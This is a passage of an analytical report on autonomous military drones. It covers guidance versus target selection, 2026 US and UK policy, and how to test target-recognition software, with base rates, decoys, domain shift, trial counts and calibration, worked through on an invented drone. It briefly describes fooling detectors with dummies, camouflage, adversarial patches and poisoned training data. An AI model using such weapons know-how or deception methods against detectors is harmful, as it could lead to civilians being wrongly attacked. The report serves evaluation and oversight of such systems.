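- p = 0.5 gives a 50 per cent chance of passing.
- p = 0.6 gives about 65 per cent.
- p = 0.9 gives about 97 per cent.

If all seven companies' drones were equally accurate, the chance that exactly six would pass would be about 18 per cent at a hit rate of 60 per cent and about 17 per cent at a hit rate of 90 per cent. The published result therefore barely helps to distinguish between these two hit rates. The ministry's description also does not include jamming or civilian traffic, the two conditions that would matter most on the hypothetical drone's road.

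The ministry also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but ten times as many flights at an unchanged hit rate would produce the same rise. Kateryna Bondar gave a higher figure in a 2025 report for CSIS, writing that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These wide, round ranges look more like a summary of field experience than a count of recorded launches. They could still be roughly right, since a drone that no longer depends on its radio link at the last moment ought to hit more often. Neither figures from a ministry that wants the technology to spread nor a think tank's estimate can replace an independent trial that counts every launch.

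### Guidance and selection

A hit rate tests guidance, which means steering to a target that somebody has already chosen. Even a perfect hit rate would not test the most important function, selection, which means deciding which object to attack. A weapon with excellent guidance can still strike the wrong lorry.

To tell guiding from selecting, an engineer can imagine two similar vehicles in front of the drone and ask what determines which one it hits. The machine is only guiding if the operator's earlier choice determines the target, but it is selecting if the software's best match does, even though a person launched it and told it what to look for. Van Diggelen and colleagues treat the distinction as a spectrum. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch, but a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by sound requires more interpretation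 by the machine, because people described its target less exactly.

Some weapons select their own targets. Ukraine's Saker Scout uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* (2026). The Russian V2U can reportedly carry out the whole sequence without an operator, though Just Security's account draws on intelligence from Ukraine, Russia's adversary. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone did so inside an area mapped by a person. Such a map limits where the drone can make a mistake, but it doesn't help the drone tell vehicles apart. A boundary around the hypothetical road, for example, would still contain all 980 civilian vehicles.

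It remains unclear how commonly drones choose their own targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to do so when jamming prevents direct control. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, full autonomy is rare, and most systems use autonomy for the final approach, to navigate through jamming or to avoid collisions. Both accounts may be right if the ability to choose targets is spreading faster than its use.

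Guidance can also become target selection during a mission. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval covers hunting the tanks individually. The invented drone could have the same problem with one vehicle. If its approved target drives under a bridge and the software resumes the attack on the nearest match, the software has chosen a new target. Designers can avoid this by cancelling the approval whenever the software loses track of the target, but this will also prevent some legitimate attacks.

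On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that, according to one theory in the Latvian military, the drones were aiming at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, possibly after jamming disrupted them. If so, the software recognised the right type of target but selected one in the wrong country. The theory is unproven, and interference could have sent the drones off course without any mistaken lock.

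### What governments proposed in 2026

An unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026, described in a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, foresees AI acting under human monitoring. Its new chapter on the future goes further, stating that the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and states that commanders remain responsible whatever tool they use.

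A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But neither specifies which actions the machine would initiate. Letting software start a search on its own poses little danger, but letting it start an attack could kill someone. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that they hoped for an automatic check against public maps that flags anomalies for a person to review. Such a check would add to what the machine does alone without giving it more power to attack.

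Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop but that forces must be able to remove them "when required", because adversaries would not care about having one. He insisted that this fitted existing policy, and it might. The UK told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but it defined them as weapons without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A weapon that chose its own targets within limits set by a person could fall outside that definition and still count as autonomous under the American definition. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, called the defence ministry's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness"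 in a Computer Weekly article.

Although the UK's prime minister and defence secretary both changed over the summer, as Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in October, in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, that the new government had strengthened its commitment to military AI. In November, Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticised the defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, engineers cannot compare a predicted rate of wrong engagements with the actual rate.

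### Necessity and competence

Van Diggelen and colleagues list three reasons an armed force might give up human control: the radio link may fail, events may move too fast, or there may be too many machines for the available operators. Each is a real problem, and each supports autonomy for some functions better than for others.

The argument for letting a machine fire without approval because of speed is strongest in air defence. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office, automatic systems have been shooting at incoming missiles and aircraft for over 20 years, and the UK operates one called Phalanx. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass drone attack, requiring a person to approve every interception can lead to more deaths than using a supervised system that fires immediately. That seems right, partly because an incoming missile is fast, heads for a defended place and resembles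 little else in the sky. The argument is weaker for a lorry on a road, which moves slowly among hundreds of similar vehicles, and the invented drone can usually keep watching it while the supervisor takes a second look.

Whether people can properly check the targets a machine finds depends partly on staffing. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software, which picks out possible targets in video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds around the clock. At that rate, a single analyst could do little more than click "approve", but ten on duty at once would have more than eight minutes for each target. Ukraine may not have ten to spare, since the same article describes front-line units at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that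 critics at a Washington hearing in September warned of this mismatch between the speed of targeting and people's capacity to check it. A team could use the time it saves for checking, so Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, goes too far in saying that faster targeting will "inevitably" mean more civilian casualties.

Jamming is a good reason to put guidance and abort functions on board the drone, but a much weaker reason to let the drone select targets. Interference that cuts off the operator can also disrupt satellite navigation, so the drone may have to act alone when its position estimate is least reliable. A camera that has already locked on to a vehicle is less affected, because radio interference does not blur the image.

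In all three cases, the argument from necessity establishes only that some targets escape without autonomy. We cannot infer from that, or from an adversary's willingness to take the risk, how often the machine would attack the wrong vehicle. The same standard applies to people. A supervisor who approves every alert adds little, so removing that supervisor might barely change the error rate. Only measurements with and without a supervisor, under the same conditions, can settle which arrangement is safer.

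Until someone makes those measurements, the hypothetical drone can navigate, search and track alone within tested limits, and its software can propose targets. If jamming cuts the link before the supervisor approves a vehicle, the drone does not attack. If the link fails after approval, the weapon may continue to that vehicle while the track holds and the approval remains valid. Otherwise, it must abort.

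## Testing whether the machine recognises the right target

Engineers have to test the invented drone's recognition software by showing it vehicles and counting the results, but first they need to decide what it should recognise.

### Detection, type and lawfulness

"Recognising a target" can mean three tasks. The easiest is detection, which means finding a vehicle in the image. Naming the vehicle's type is harder, because a military lorry and a civilian one can look almost the same from the air. The hardest is establishing that attacking the vehicle would be lawful.

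A good score on an easy recognition task is weak evidence that a model can do a harder one. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested software on pictures of tanks and cars but merged them into a single class, "vehicle". A model could score 100 per cent on that test without being able to tell a tank from a car. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that a person would still have to assess the threat.

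Whether an attack is lawful depends partly on facts that the image may not show. The crew of a military lorry may be trying to surrender, or the lorry may be parked where an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 articles from 2013 to 2023 on autonomous weapons. It found that attempts to translate the law and rules of engagement into software had mostly failed, and that no practical method could imitate a judgement of proportionality. Those articles predate today's models, but even a much better model cannot recover a fact that the camera did not record.

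In the Kabul strike of August 2021, the team completed the two easier tasks, finding the car and recognising it as a white Corolla, and then followed it for eight hours. *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception* quotes an Air Force investigator who attributed the mistake to how people interpreted intelligence and connected it with the car's movements. Software that correctly labelled the car "white Corolla" would not have prevented the deaths of ten civilians.

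For the invented drone, "target" therefore means only a vehicle of the type it is looking for. An alert can be correct in this sense even if an attack would be unlawful, and the tests described below cannot show whether it would be.

### The confusion matrix

The software either sends an alert about a vehicle or does not, and the vehicle either is a target or is not. Engineers call the table that counts the four possible results a confusion matrix. Suppose that the invented software detects 90 per cent of targets and has a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, which means that it labels 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles as targets. In a search of 1,000 vehicles, it would produce these results on average:

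| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 18 right alerts | 2 misses | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 19.6 false alerts | 960.4 correct dismissals | 980 |
| Total | 37.6 | 962.4 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 37.6 alerts, or 48 per cent, are right. A supervisor who approved every alert would send weapons against more civilian vehicles than military ones.

This can be surprising, because 90 per cent and 2 per cent both sound like good results. But there are 49 civilian vehicles for every target, so a small share of them can outnumber a large share of the targets. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is:

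d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

With the base rate at 2 per cent and the detection rate at 90 per cent, the false alarm rate has a large effect:

| False alarm rate | Right alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18 | about 2 | 90% |
| 2% | 18 | 19.6 | 48% |
| 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when targets are rare. The hypothetical software classifies 978.4 out of 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its accuracy is 97.8 per cent. A program that never sent an alert would miss every target but classify all 980 civilian vehicles correctly, giving it an accuracy of 98 per cent.

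A supplier can also mislead a buyer, perhaps without meaning to, by testing on equal numbers of targets and civilian vehicles. With 500 of each, the same software would send 450 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so 98 per cent of its alerts would be correct. That percentage depends on the mix of vehicles, which is different on the road. A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, then apply the base rate of the place where the drone will fly.

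The two rates have to come from the same version of the software at the same setting. Recognition software usually gives each object a score and sends an alert if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts and more misses, and a supplier could quote the detection rate at a low threshold and the false alarm rate at a high one. (How far to trust the score of one particular vehicle is a separate question.)

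The buyer also has to ask whether the supplier counted false alarms per vehicle or per picture. The invented rate of 2 per cent is per vehicle, but a drone may photograph each vehicle many times. If the rate were 2 per cent per picture, and the software checked ten independent pictures of a civilian vehicle, the chance of at least one false alert would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Successive pictures are far from independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it could still be well above 2 per cent.

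### New places and bad weather

Recognition software picks up regularities in its training pictures, and some of these are accidental. If most of the tanks in the pictures stand on snow, the software may associate snow with tanks. Its accuracy can then drop when the background, light, weather or camera changes. Researchers call such a change a domain shift.

Liezenga and colleagues measured how well detection models trained on everyday civilian pictures work on military ones. Their test pictures, 3,316 frames from 80 videos, came from a drone over a military site in France and from ground cameras at a test facility in Norway. Some show snow, rain or vehicles half hidden by trees. The pictures are not public, so none of the models could have been trained on them.

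The study scores models by average precision, which summarises how many detections are right as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent. A detection counts as correct if the model's box and the true outline overlap enough, usually by at least half of the area they cover together. On pictures taken from the air, the best model scored 18.7 per cent without further training. After training on VisDrone, a large collection of civilian drone pictures from China, the best score was 27.1 per cent. No model exceeded 10 per cent on a stricter version of the measure for small objects seen from the air, those no larger in area than 32 by 32 pixels.

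These scores do not show how well a fielded weapon would perform, because none of the models had trained on military pictures of this kind, and one of them, YOLOv5, dates from 2020. The models also lost marks for some harmless errors, such as leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box. All the aerial pictures came from France and all the ground pictures came from Norway, so the study cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place. But its main conclusion, that training on pictures from the intended setting is still crucial, seems sound, so a good score on civilian pictures would be a poor reason to buy software for the invented drone.

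Location can affect a detector's accuracy even when the task stays civilian. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained four car detectors on aerial pictures from New Zealand or from a mixed public collection, then tested them on pictures from Utah. The detectors' average precision ranged from 50 to 71 per cent. To measure the effect of the change of location, we would need to compare these scores with those of detectors trained on pictures from Utah.

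Fang and colleagues also improved the scores by training detectors with artificial pictures of Utah. They generated these pictures using real ones labelled only as containing a vehicle or not, and the best detector trained with them reached 75.7 per cent. A military team that can photograph a new area in advance might use the same approach to prepare its software without marking every vehicle by hand.

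General-purpose software did much worse in the same study. Detectors that find whatever object a user names scored between 9 and 18 per cent, and general models that handle both text and images, including Gemini, detected cars poorly in aerial images. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better. A model's performance on ordinary photographs doesn't reliably predict its performance on aerial ones, so anyone who wants to use one in a drone should test it on aerial pictures.

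*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could name the type of a military vehicle, which none of these detectors had to do. A general model with no special training for the task sorted 289 pictures of vehicles, cut from three public videos from Ukraine, into broad types such as armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled artillery. It was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the one with the poorest footage. Its accuracy across all 289 pictures works out at about 78 per cent. A commander who knew only that average would not expect the model to fail more than half the time on poor footage.

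*AVID* (2026), which deals with tiny aerial targets seen by ordinary and infrared cameras, also concludes from earlier work that averaging over several kinds of disturbance can hide failures in one of them. *REOBench* (2025) reports a milder loss for one model, whose average precision at finding objects in overhead pictures fell from 62.3 to 56.8 per cent when averaged over twelve kinds of image damage. That average hides a larger drop, to 51.6 per cent, when the scale of the picture changed. The scale changes whenever a drone climbs or descends.

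The invented false alarm rate of 2 per cent could itself be such an average. If the rate were 1 per cent in clear air and 11 per cent in dust, and a tenth of the test vehicles appeared in dust, the average would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 per cent. A search carried out entirely in dust would then produce about 108 false alerts. Even if the software still found 18 targets, only 14 per cent of its alerts would be right.

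Retraining a model can make it more accurate on clean pictures but less accurate in snow. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a general image model could tell apart 18 types of military vehicle. Retraining only the model's last stage raised its accuracy on clean pictures from 55.6 to 84.0 per cent. But with simulated snow over 30 per cent of the picture, the retrained model scored 43.1 per cent and the original 49.1 per cent. A buyer who compared the two only on clean pictures would have chosen the one that did worse in that snow. A version retrained in full avoided this trade-off, scoring 93.3 per cent on clean pictures and doing at least as well as the original at every level of snow.

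Van Woerden and colleagues also found that the kind of obstruction matters as much as the amount. Another model lost 21.6 percentage points when wide bars covered about 80 per cent of the picture, but 60.2 points when rain streaks covered the same area. Bars leave whole pieces of a vehicle visible, while rain streaks obscure parts of every piece. The tests used public photographs, many of them sharp and well centred, with grey marks added to simulate snow and rain. The results are useful for comparing models but cannot predict a drone's error rate in a real storm.

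Switching to a night camera is also a change of conditions. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes substantial differences within and between collections of infrared pictures taken by drones, so engineers would have to test the invented drone's night camera separately.

### Decoys and disguise

Unlike snow, which covers everyone's vehicles alike, an opponent can study the software and choose what to show it. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) notes that armies have long used dummy tanks and mock airbases to mislead aerial reconnaissance.

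Suppose an opponent adds 20 dummies of the target type to the 1,000 vehicles on the invented road, and the software reacts to them as it does to real targets. It sends 18 more false alerts, and the share of alerts that are correct falls from 48 to 32 per cent. Repeating the original test would not reveal the problem, because the software performs as well as before on the original 1,000 vehicles. A strike on a dummy wastes a weapon, and if the dummy is beside a house, the strike could also kill the people inside.

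Disguising a military vehicle as a civilian one leads the machine to miss it. The miss itself harms no civilians, but if engineers lower the detection threshold to catch disguised vehicles, the machine will also flag more ordinary lorries. A rise in the false alarm rate from 2 to 5 per cent would increase false alerts from 19.6 to 49 per search, which could lead to more civilians being harmed.

Some deceptions target software rather than people. In *ARMOR* (2026), deceptive patches cut an aerial detector's confidence from 0.47 to 0.23 in pictures already degraded by simulated weather. *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception* raises the danger that an opponent with access to the training data could plant false examples in it. An ordinary test will usually miss both tricks because neither appears in ordinary pictures.

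A test programme needs people whose job is to fool the software with nets, paint, dummies and anything else an opponent could plausibly use. If they succeed in six attempts out of ten, they have proved that a weakness exists, but the software would not necessarily fail 60 per cent of the time in war, because an opponent may never discover the trick or may use it on every vehicle.

### How many trials a claim needs

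A supplier who reports no failures has still not shown that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before such a clean result became very unlikely, usually meaning a chance of 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The result is called the 95 per cent upper bound:

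- 30 trials without a failure: below about 10 per cent
- 300 trials: below about 1 per cent
- 3,000 trials: below about 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000

If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so a supplier needs about 4,700 trials to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000.

Van Woerden and colleagues had about 30 test pictures of each of 18 vehicle types. This is enough to compare models across all the types, but even if a model named every picture of one type correctly, its true error rate for that type could still be close to 10 per cent.

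The claim being tested determines what counts as a trial. For a claim about false alarms, each civilian vehicle is a trial, and three searches of the invented road would supply 2,940. Testing a claim about missed targets requires targets, which are much rarer. At 20 per search, the engineers would need 150 searches to see 3,000, so in practice they would have to stage many of the encounters.

The same uncertainty affects rates that are well above zero. Suppose the invented drone's rates came from one test search, in which the software found 18 of 20 targets and raised 20 false alerts on 980 civilian vehicles. The 95 per cent range would be about 1.3 to 3.1 per cent for the false alarm rate and, because there were only 20 targets, about 70 to 97 per cent for the detection rate. Even if the detection rate were exactly 90 per cent, the share of alerts that were right could be from about 37 to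 59 per cent. The later calculations for the invented drone treat 90 and 2 per cent as exact to simplify the arithmetic, although no real test could justify doing so.

Testing each condition separately multiplies the work. Four kinds of weather, three times of day and two types of road make 24 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each would take about 72,000 trials without a failure. Few programmes could afford this with real aircraft, so they have to concentrate on the combinations that matter most and either accept weaker claims about the others or forbid flights in them.

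### Repeated scenes, simulation and updates

The 3/n rule applies to independent trials, and pictures from a video are rarely independent. Suppose a test uses 3,000 pictures, showing 30 civilian vehicles 100 times each. If the software always treats the same vehicle in the same way, the test contains 30 trials and the upper bound is about 10 per cent, a hundred times the 0.1 per cent that the supplier might claim.

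Most cases lie in between. For n pictures in equal groups of m, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where r measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 3,000 pictures, groups of 100 and r = 0.5, the effective number is about 59, and the upper bound is roughly 5 per cent.

Research datasets have this problem too. The 654 aerial frames in Liezenga and colleagues' test came from 13 videos, all shot at one site. Alblas and colleagues found direct evidence of the repetition when they built a tool that groups test pictures by their surroundings, to find the conditions in which a model fails. The tool worked fairly well on photographs of dogs, which people take in all sorts of places, but it largely sorted the 289 Ukrainian pictures of vehicles back into the three original videos, which means they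 contain little more than three settings.

Engineers can reduce the problem by counting vehicles, places and days instead of frames. They should also keep all the pictures of any one vehicle in either the training set or the test set. If neighbouring frames end up in both, the software may pass because it was trained on nearly identical pictures.

Simulation can provide thousands of scenes at little cost, including some that would be dangerous to stage. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial pictures in six kinds of weather. But 3,000 simulated successes set an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator, and the rate on a real road could be higher. *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of software that detects people in search-and-rescue pictures, cites earlier work in which effects that followed the geometry of a scene exposed failures that flat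 image filters had missed. Fog, for instance, should hide a distant lorry more than a near one. Before relying on a simulator, a team should run some of the same cases in simulation and in reality, and check that the software fails in the same ones. A simulator that passes this check can reduce the number of flights, and one that doesn't can still suggest where to look for weaknesses.

After a software update, the earlier trials describe only the old version. Retraining can change the software's response to any picture, including pictures unrelated to the reason for the update. For example, the change that raised the model's score by 28 points on clean pictures also lowered it by 6 in simulated snow.

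Rerunning the old test pictures after each update takes little effort and catches some of these losses. But if developers study the failures and retrain the software until it passes, the test has become part of the training, and the 3/n rule no longer applies to a clean result. The programme needs to keep some pictures hidden from the developers and replace them once they have influenced the design.

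### American test guidance

The Pentagon separates developmental testing, which checks a design against its requirements, from operational testing, in which ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, and another of the department's guidebooks (September 2025) covers it for autonomous systems. Since December 2024, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has set policy and procedures for operational and live-fire tests of both AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

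The invented drone needs both developmental and operational tests. Developmental tests can establish its detection and false alarm rates, but an operational test is needed to find out what happens when a supervisor receives 38 alerts in one search and about 20 of them are wrong.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from its test office, says that many AI components are challenging to test comprehensively and that the available methods are still emerging. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. A new version of the drone's software might find 95 per cent of targets and still be less useful than the old one because it sends its alerts after the vehicles have driven out of sight.

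CNAS also wants the Pentagon to broaden its safety rules for tests, because a failure in an uncrewed system poses a different risk to human life from one in a crewed system. This is reasonable for an unarmed drone that may crash into an empty field, and it could help programmes run the many trials they need. It is less persuasive for tests with live weapons, which can kill people on the ground whether or not anyone is on board.

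Two US defence authors, Jin and Kapusta (2025), propose a framework based on claims, together with continuous oversight. In this kind of approach, a programme states exactly what it believes about a system and attaches evidence to each claim. A claim for the invented drone might be that "version 3 has a false alarm rate of at most 2 per cent per vehicle on this road, in dry daylight". Its evidence would list the vehicles, places and dates of the tests. Officials deciding whether to approve the system can then see what the figure covers, and that it does not apply to version 4 or to snowy conditions. Precisely worded claims can still rest on weak evidence, such as tests on only 30 vehicles, each filmed 100 times.

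### Lawless's claim about machine learning

Lawless doubts that machine learning can help a team facing uncertainty or conflict. The main evidence is two errors by Facebook's software, which once labelled a video of a car wash as a first-person shooter and a video of a shooting as a car crash.

The Facebook example is weaker evidence of the limits of machine learning than it looks, partly because of the base rate. A data scientist there estimated that about 1 post in 1,000 broke the rules on hate speech, or 5 million of the 5 billion posts a day. Software with the hypothetical drone's rates would catch 4.5 million of these and wrongly flag almost 100 million others. A company that wants to avoid deleting innocent posts has to set a very high threshold for deletion and let most hate speech through. The low share of hate speech that Facebook deleted may therefore reflect its reluctance to make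 false accusations as much as the limits of the software.

The software can be useful even when its results are uncertain. In the hypothetical example, the drone starts with 1,000 vehicles, of which 2 per cent are targets, and the software narrows these to about 38, of which 48 per cent are targets. The supervisor still has to make a hard decision about each one, but has far fewer vehicles to examine.

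Lawless's argument is stronger when the conditions are new. The model correctly named 88 per cent of vehicles in one Ukrainian video but 45 per cent in another, where it could not compensate for the poor footage. The improvement in Utah suggests, however, that such a loss of accuracy is not always permanent.

His argument is strongest for conflict, because an opponent can change the mix of cases on purpose. This undermines testing as much as learning, since the 3/n rule also assumes that future cases will come from the same mix as the trials. Three thousand successes against last month's vehicles set no upper bound on the failure rate against vehicles that the opponent repainted this morning, and more trials against the old vehicles would not provide one.

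Machine learning does not always fail in conflict, however. Most of the companies in Ukraine's September 2026 drone trial passed, although the trial tested guidance and not target recognition among civilian traffic. People also fail under uncertainty and conflict, as they did in Kabul. To show that machine learning is unsuitable, he would need evidence that it does worse than people in the same conditions, and neither of his cases provides it.

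He could defend the narrower claim that a test's error rate applies only while the vehicles on the road resemble those in the test. On the hypothetical road, the first confirmed dummy or repainted lorry would be enough reason to stop relying on the 2 per cent figure until engineers had retested the software.

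## Measuring uncertainty about a single target

The invented drone's false alarm rate of 2 per cent describes how the software performs over many vehicles, but the supervisor has to decide about one. Alerts are right 48 per cent of the time on average, though some come from much clearer pictures than others. Engineers can measure the uncertainty of a particular identification in several ways, each of which relies on assumptions that a change in the weather or an opponent's actions can invalidate.

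### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the data themselves, and more training cannot remove it. Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, give examples of both for search-and-rescue drones. A model may have low confidence about a person in snow because its training pictures contained no snow, and adding snowy pictures would help. Glare, vibration and objects blocking the view add aleatoric uncertainty. If glare hides the cab of a lorry on the invented road, more training cannot recover the missing detail in that picture.

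The uncertainty is irreducible only for that picture, though. The drone can reduce uncertainty about the lorry by flying to the other side of the road and taking a picture without glare.

The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies, even when the mistakes look alike. Huang and Mayer (2026), in *Not All Confusion Is Equal*, studied software that names aircraft types in overhead images. It tended to confuse the Airbus A330 with the Boeing 787, which are almost the same size. Their size distributions overlapped by 0.945 on a scale from 0 to 1, so more pictures would not help the software separate them by size, though other visible features might. The software also confused the A220 with the A350, whose sizes hardly overlap, because it had learned the boundary between them poorly. More examples should improve that. If the drone's target shares its chassis with a civilian lorry, a buyer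 could spend a great deal on training pictures when a sharper camera would help more.

### Uncertainty about the question

A team can also reliably answer the wrong question. Before the Kabul strike, the crew had watched the car long enough to tell whether it was the one they had followed. But the strike depended on whether the driver was a threat, and another hour of perfect tracking would have told the crew little about that. The investigator quoted in *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception* found confirmation bias and communication breakdowns among the causes.

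A supervisor can make a similar mistake when there is no alert. A detector gives a confidence score for each object it finds, but *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that it does not give the probability that an area is empty. In *AegisBench*, the audit of search-and-rescue software, three detectors missed every person in two sets of aerial pictures in simulated low light comparable to a dim dusk. On 300 real night pictures taken by drones, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. The operator would have seen empty frames with no warning. On the invented road, a supervisor who reads "no people detected" as "no people near the vehicle" could approve a strike beside a crowd.

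### Entropy of a prediction

Recognition software usually produces a raw score for each possible label and then converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1. If z is the raw score for a label, the usual conversion, called softmax, is:

p(label) = e^z(label) / sum of e^z over all labels

Entropy summarises how evenly those numbers are spread:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

With two labels, it runs from 0 bits, when one label has all the probability, to 1 bit, when the labels are level:

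- 99 per cent against 1 per cent: 0.08 bits
- 90 against 10: 0.47 bits
- 50 against 50: 1 bit

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, not how much anyone has learned. Before the software examines a vehicle on the invented road, the chance that it is a target is 2 per cent and the entropy is 0.14 bits. After an alert, the chance rises to 48 per cent and the entropy to just under 1 bit. The alert was informative, but it left the team less certain because they had good reason beforehand to think the vehicle was civilian.

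The calculation assumes that the software's numbers are genuine probabilities, but the conversion doesn't guarantee this. The numbers add up to 1 whatever the camera sees. If the only labels are "target" and "civilian vehicle", the software must divide 100 per cent between them even when it sees a haystack under a tarpaulin, and it may give 99 per cent to "target". The entropy would then be low, which would make the error look safe. Abraham and colleagues warn that a model can be wrong with high confidence when conditions differ from its training data.

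### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the machine is right. To measure it, engineers sort test detections into groups of similar confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct, and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (detections in group / all detections) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a test produces 100 detections. Sixty have an average confidence of 90 per cent, and 45 of them (75 per cent) are correct. The other 40 have an average confidence of 60 per cent, and 22 of them (55 per cent) are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

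Software can be well calibrated without being useful. A program that gave every vehicle on the invented road a 2 per cent chance of being a target would be perfectly calibrated, because 2 per cent of the vehicles are targets, but it would not help anyone find them. Calibration also depends on the mix of vehicles. In a test with equal numbers of targets and civilian vehicles, the invented software's alerts are right 98 per cent of the time, so a screen that showed "98 per cent" beside each alert would be accurate. On the road, where only 48 per cent of alerts are right, the same figure would be 50 percentage points too high.

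*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) gives some idea of what is achievable, reporting a calibration error of 0.051 for a system that detects drones in ordinary and infrared video. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the raw scores by one number chosen on separate data, raised the error slightly to 0.058. Someone has to test such corrections, because they can make a good detector's calibration worse.

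The same researchers also tested whether the most uncertain detections were the ones that turned out wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two versions of the model scored 0.96 and 0.97 over all detections. On close-ups of the detected objects alone, the scores fell to 0.71 and 0.61. The researchers call the close-up test exploratory, but the close-ups resemble what the invented drone's supervisor sees. The results suggest that an uncertainty score can be very good at identifying errors overall and still be mediocre at identifying them in the images a supervisor sees.

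Calibration also depends on which detections count as correct, usually those whose box overlaps the object's true outline by at least half. If a box is 2 pixels off both horizontally and vertically, the overlap is 88 per cent for an object 60 pixels square but 29 per cent for one 6 pixels square, so only the larger object counts as correctly detected. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on tiny people in infrared drone images, argues that this effect corrupts training when developers build calibration into it, and that rescaling the scores afterwards cannot undo the damage.

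A calibration correction may not carry over when the drone climbs and vehicles appear smaller in the picture. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* used detectors' confidence scores to estimate whether areas of a picture were empty. A correction cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002 for areas of one size, but for other sizes the error was about as high as before the correction.

On fog, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work with driving images, where recalibration improved the confidence scores but the detector still located objects less accurately. A well-calibrated score could therefore show the supervisor that an alert in fog is unreliable, but it could not make the alert more reliable. Vehicles that the software missed would have no score to check.

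### Disagreement among models

Engineers can train several models for the same task and compare their answers. A standard measure of disagreement takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions:

disagreement = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Four invented models looking at one vehicle might produce any of these results:

| Probability of "target" from each model | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
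|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

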